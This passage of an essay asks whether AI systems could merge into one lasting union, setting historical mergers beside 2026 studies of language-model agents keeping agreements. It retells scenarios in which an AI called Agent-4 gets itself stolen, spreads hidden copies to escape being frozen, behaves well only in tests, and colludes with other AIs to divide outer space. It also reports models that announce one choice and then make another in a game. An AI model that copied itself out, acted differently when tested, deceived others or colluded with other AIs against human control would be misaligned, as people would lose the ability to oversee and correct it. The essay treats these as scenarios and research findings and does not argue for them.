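In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model make their own agreements while each tried to cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each copy's only goal was to raise its own score. One had red chips and the other had blue. Entering a square used up a chip of its colour, so the players often had to promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves. They failed to keep these promises 32 percent of the time on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

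Contracts helped when the game's software enforced them automatically. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract and 79 percent with one. Neither player could overrule the software, so it served as a third-party enforcer, much like a court. The improvement is therefore evidence that AI systems can use an enforcer, but not that they can keep agreements without one.

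The stronger party may also have little reason to sign. On boards where only one player could finish alone, an automatic contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. England had a reason to pay for a union with Scotland because it feared a hostile neighbour, but the stronger player on these boards faced no such threat.

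These models are less capable than the best of late 2026, but greater capability won't necessarily make AI systems more faithful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites another 2026 experiment in which stronger reasoners were quicker to stop cooperating in games they played only once.

### Copies and the power of exit

The camps at Mizuho lasted partly because bankers stayed for decades. An AI system has no career, and its operator can delete it in seconds. But long-standing loyalty was not the only reason camps survived. The pilots at US Airways defended their places on the seniority list that decided their pay, and an AI system that kept its old goals after a merger would have a similar motive to defend them.

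In *AI 2027*, neither of the original AI systems is meant to survive. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes what might happen if both did. An American system, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal it so that it can ally with a Chinese system. To prevent either from defecting, the two form what the scenario calls a "corporate merger", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both work throughout a Chinese company.

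This union does not last long. The company soon freezes Agent-4's copies, but Agent-4 has already sent others to computers around the world. The partners keep working together but never come to want the same things. By December they are negotiating separate shares of outer space, with 50 percent for the Chinese system, 25 percent for Agent-4, and the rest for a third AI that represents the United States and its allies.

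The three systems then design a successor to enforce their bargain, and all three continue to exist. The chips it needs take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5 percent is hidden. Even at the end, the AI systems are only fairly sure that the successor will honour the deal. A story can't show that such a plan would work, but it indicates how much a writer who takes the idea seriously thinks it would require.

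Ngo argued that copying could make agreements harder for AI systems to keep than they are for people. A person has a body, which makes it difficult to hide from the government, but code that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and disappear. Scotland's parliament couldn't keep a copy of itself when it voted itself out of existence in 1707. An AI system could do roughly that, so it might be more able to leave a union than any human member.

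However, a hidden copy is of little use without chips to run on, because an AI needs computing power to pursue any goal (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). A copy on a few rented machines would be weak against a successor that controlled everything else. Both sides could therefore tolerate some hidden copies as long as neither had secret datacentres, which are easier to find than files.

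Arbel and colleagues propose companies that people would own and AI systems would run. They predict that the AI managers would share control only with AI systems that had the same goals, since a partner with other goals might take the company's assets for itself. If so, AI systems would mostly unite with those that already shared their goals, unlike in Dai's merger. They assume a working legal system, in which AI systems with different goals can trade safely and have less need to merge.

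### Habits that don't match

The economist Robin Hanson found it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He had written earlier that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." This puzzled Dai, who thought most of the difficulty of coordinating people came from differences in their values.

Weber and Camerer's experiment partly supports Hanson, since the students' merged firms slowed down even though everyone wanted to be quick. But the slowdown was mostly temporary, which suggests that habits alone seldom keep willing partners apart for long.

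AI systems that share both goals and habits can coordinate very well without negotiating. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, gave copies of the same model a shared map and had each choose a destination. When two copies chose the same place, each independently named which of them should have it. For five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed on the first attempt in more than 90 percent of conflicts, and for the best model they agreed in 99 percent. A merger of rivals would probably involve systems trained by different companies, and these systems don't necessarily share habits.

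Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models from different companies play games together. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If all five order the cheap meal, each scores 3, and if all order the expensive one, each scores 2. If only one orders the expensive meal, that diner scores 6.8 and the others each score 1.8. The models played ten rounds and announced what they would choose before ordering.

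| Group of five | Average score of the single model | Average score of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama 4 Maverick, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama 4 Maverick, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All the models were instructed to maximise their own outcome. The researchers think Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. When the others announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it too and pay for the expensive ones they actually ordered. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcement. The gap between Llama and the other models appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

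Weber and Camerer's students largely recovered within ten rounds, probably because everyone gained from being understood. GPT and Claude had no reason to clear up the misunderstanding because they gained from it. When they played each other, they began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they honestly announced the expensive meal. Their trust in each other rose even though they never cooperated. Honest communication is therefore not enough for a merger, although two systems would need it to design a successor.

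Dai's broader reply to Hanson was that designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well because coordination is so useful. A critic answered that evolution often favors those who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai said he meant cooperation with some guarantee that it is mutual. This is reasonable, but it makes good coordination depend on enforcement again.

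### What the bargain left out

The Portuguese joined Spain in 1580 on terms that didn't provide for the wars of the 1620s and 1630s. AI systems might foresee more than Philip II did, but they would also be making a bargain meant to last much longer.

Wyse and colleagues' contracts were incomplete even on a board of 16 squares. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered about 2.6 squares per game instead of the four needed, so the AI players had to make new trades for the rest. With contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at every move, the players proposed fewer than half as many trades as with automatic contracts, and both finished in only 46 percent of games, fewer than with no contract. When the players turned down a trade, they usually said that the contract already covered what they needed. The researchers warn that precise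 automatic contracts may do badly where nobody can foresee every outcome.

*AI 2027* mentions two kinds of successor. One always obeys an agreed treaty, so it has no instructions for situations the treaty doesn't cover. The other pursues a compromise between both sides' interests, so it can work out what to do in those situations too. Dai's weighted average is of the second kind, since a utility function scores every possible outcome.

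But a complete goal can produce results that one side would hate. One of the two original goals may turn out to be much easier to achieve, as one reader of Dai's 2019 post pointed out. For example, a successor that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples loses nothing by dividing its steel equally, as long as a kilogram makes as many of one as the other. If it then discovers a process that makes 10 percent more paperclips from each kilogram, it will stop making staples. The change would be less abrupt if each extra paperclip mattered less than the one before.

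The AI that wanted staples might have accepted this risk as a fair gamble. A human partner in the same position could renegotiate, as Austria and Hungary did every ten years, or try to leave. The staple AI can do neither because it no longer exists, and the successor has no reason to reopen the deal. The merger would look united from outside, even though one of the AIs that formed it had gained nothing.

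### Would people see a merger coming?

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, accepts that AI systems will eventually coordinate better than people do. But he expects this ability to improve gradually, so that power also concentrates gradually and people notice the harm in time to respond. He also thinks people will hand over control of the world while AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. On this view, people wouldn't face a sudden merger of everything while they were still in charge. A critic replied that sufficiently advanced systems could still end up acting as one agent, even if they improve gradually.

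Human unions suggest that both could be right. England and Scotland shared a king for 104 years, and trade, law and war tied them more closely together in that time. Yet the English Parliament rejected incorporation in 1607, and talks failed in 1670. The union then took about two years, from England's threats in 1705 to a common parliament in 1707. The conditions for a merger can build slowly, and the merger itself can still happen quickly. People who watched AI systems become better at keeping agreements would have some warning of a merger, but they might not know how close it was.

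### How far the comparison goes

AI systems could probably form a lasting union more easily than humans have. They could design their successor and test a copy of it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it control of their resources, which no human negotiators have been able to do. These tests would be imperfect, because a capable system may recognise them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 behaves well in tests partly because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. But even imperfect tests would give AI systems evidence that Chrysler's managers lacked.

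In another respect, the human cases may make merging look too easy. Companies merge under laws that somebody else enforces, and national governments hold merged towns together. The US Airways pilots could turn to federal courts and still took more than eleven years to settle their dispute. Two AI systems that held most of the world's power between them would have no court above them. They would be more like kingdoms, which often settled such disputes by war.

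Anyone who argues that AI systems will merge therefore has to explain why neither side would do better by backing out before the handover is complete. The pilots of Delta and Northwest handled a similar problem by ratifying a joint contract before anyone knew which side the combined seniority list would favor. AI systems could likewise give up the means to resist before they settle how much weight each one's goals will get. But this worked for the pilots because they couldn't predict the outcome, and a very capable system might be able to. Two such systems might have to set the weights by a random process they both trusted.
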